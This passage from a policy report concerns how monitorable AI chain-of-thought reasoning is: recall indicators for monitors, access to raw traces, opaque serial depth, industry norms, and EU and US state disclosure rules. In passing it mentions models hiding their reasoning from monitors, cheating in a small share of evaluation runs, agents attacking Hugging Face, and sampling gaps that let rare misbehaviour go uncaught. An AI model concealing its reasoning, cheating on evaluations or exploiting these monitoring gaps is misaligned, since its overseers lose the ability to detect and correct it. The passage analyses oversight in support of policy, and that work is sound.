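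The detection indicator is one minus recall, so it is the most useful indicator for the calculations above. Developers should publish the false-alarm rate alongside it. Davies and Bearman also want developers to explain how the monitor they tested differs from the one they run. This would help readers judge whether the recall measured in testing applies in practice.

None of Davies and Bearman's five indicators would directly reveal training that puts pressure on the chain of thought, which they call the best-documented cause of concealment. They left out an indicator for it because outsiders can't verify it and developers regard it as highly sensitive. Their scheme might therefore have missed the cases where graders accidentally read several models' reasoning, unless the effect had shown up in another score.

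Access to raw traces scored highest of all 21 candidates, because outsiders need them to check the other results. Some developers have already shared raw traces with METR under agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may grant access for a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would generally try to share relevant details of a model's architecture with evaluators, though it worries about leaks.

Other researchers focus on architecture. Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and to have outsiders verify it. For the hypothetical 60-layer model with middle layers used ten times, this depth would be roughly 420 layers instead of 60. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, writing for Google DeepMind's institute, would require developers that move away from written reasoning to show that their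 models are no harder to monitor. A depth figure is harder to game than a test score, but it doesn't show how much useful work the model does with it.

### Industry norms and legal duties

In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that its industry publish monitorability tests, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", prefer architectures that need written steps for long reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. The norms on training and architecture apply only "all else equal", and the brief allows other considerations to override any of its recommendations. A company could therefore follow the brief and still release a less monitorable model if it judged the benefits large enough. Disclosure doesn't necessarily prevent such a release either. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released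 the model anyway.

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Their main example is the Hugging Face attack. The law often treats deliberate acts differently from accidents, and without readable reasoning, an investigator would have had less evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

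The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives regulators some evidence. According to TNW, companies that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model reaches the market. The report must cover the company's evaluations, its safeguards and any reports by external evaluators, and include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. OpenAI has signed the code, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how its practices align with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

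Five samples are enough to show an outside expert what an evaluation looks like, but not to find rare misbehaviour. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, five random samples have only a 5% chance of including a case. Samples that contain only inputs and outputs may also leave out the reasoning in which the model planned to cheat.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out a different gap in American state laws, which require developers to report safety incidents but not to keep particular evidence or investigate in a particular way. A developer could therefore routinely delete the traces that might have explained an attack by its agents and still report the attack on time.
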